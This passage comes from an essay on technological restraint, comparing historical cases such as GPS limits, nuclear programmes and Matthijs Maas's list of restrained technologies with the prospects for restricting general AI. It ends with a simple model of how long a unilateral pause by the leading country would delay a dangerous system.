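Controlling scarce equipment is not enough by itself to enforce a restriction. The United States owned every GPS satellite, but users could get around its limits on accuracy with just a cheap receiver in a known place. Substitutes can also support or undermine a restriction. Imported fuel lets a country have nuclear electricity without an enrichment plant, while differential GPS gave users the accuracy the military was withholding.

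Reduced rivalry can even lead a country to give up something it already has. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War ended and the fighting on its borders died down.

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and these five are famous partly because of how they ended. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, collected many more in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. He argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that nobody built are less memorable than dangerous new ones. They may also assume that an abandoned weapon would never have worked.

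Maas's list of about 160 candidate cases of restraint or delay is useful evidence against the belief that countries always build whatever they can, but it does not show how often restraint succeeds. If inventors and governments had seriously considered 320 technologies of this kind, the list would represent half of them, but if they had considered 16,000, it would represent only one in a hundred. The rate can't be calculated from the list because it leaves out the technologies that people built without delay.

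Some of these cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas says that early electric cars lost to petrol partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but batteries' limited range is at least as plausible an explanation. He warns in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* that many cases need further analysis, and he does not yet favour restraint as a strategy for AI. Researchers could get better evidence by listing every technology that governments proposed to restrict in, say, the 1970s, before checking what happened to each. They could then test whether the failed proposals lacked the conditions that the successful ones had.

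### AI under the same conditions

The advanced chips needed to train the largest AI models are a bottleneck, much as enrichment plants are for nuclear weapons. But less work remains once somebody has a general model than once they have reactor fuel. Building the hacking agent from gpt-oss-120B, for example, would take only a thousandth of the computation used to train the original model. On that measure, 99.9% of the work was complete when OpenAI published the weights, whereas reactor fuel has already had 71% to 84% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Uranium is also harder to obtain than a file of weights, which anyone can copy.

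Breaches would be easier to detect at some stages than at others. Inspectors could probably find a data centre large enough to train a leading model, especially if chipmakers told them who had bought the chips. A copied model on a few rented processors would be much harder to find. Inspectors would have to examine a hospital's software to tell a scan reader from a radiology assistant.

Some occupations have better substitutes for general AI than others. Forecasters and biologists would give up relatively little because they could rely on their specialised systems. Programmers and office workers have no comparable set of narrow tools, and many would be tempted to use a forbidden general model, as some Amish people are tempted by smartphones.

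Rivalry is the condition least favourable to restraint. Developers compete for customers, and governments fear that another country will gain a military advantage. Maas observes that past restraint was often easier when a technology's development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way. Developers of a nuclear-powered aircraft would have had nothing to sell until it could fly, while AI developers can sell each improved model and use the income to train the next.

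### One country alone

What one country can achieve alone depends on which harm it wants to prevent. An Amish district that refuses smartphones protects its families from most of what it dislikes about the phones, whatever other Americans do. A country worried about how its pupils and doctors would use general-purpose models could similarly keep those models out of its schools or hospitals. But its restraint would not protect it from an uncontrollable superintelligence or a new biological weapon built elsewhere.

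A pause by the leading country would still delay the danger. Suppose the leader needs another *T* months to build a dangerous system, its nearest rival is *g* months of work behind, and the rival works at *r* times the leader's speed. If the leader stops, the rival finishes after (*T* + *g*)/*r* months, so the pause delays the system by

(*T* + *g*)/*r* − *T*

months. With *T* at 24, *g* at 6 and equal speeds, the delay is six months. MIRI has likewise estimated that an American pause alone might buy around six months.

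The result depends on the rival's speed. If the rival worked at 80% of the leader's pace, the same pause would gain thirteen and a half months. This could happen if the rival had relied on the leader's published research, on copying the answers of the leader's models, or on chips that the leader's government then refused to export. If the rival hired the leader's idle researchers and worked 20% faster, the pause would gain only one month. A country pausing alone would therefore gain more time if it also restricted exports of chips and know-how, although a rival might respond by building its own supply, as Europe and China did with satellite navigation.

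Six months could be valuable if a government had a specific use for them, such as repairing hospital software or negotiating with the rival. A much longer delay would require the rival to stop or slow down too.
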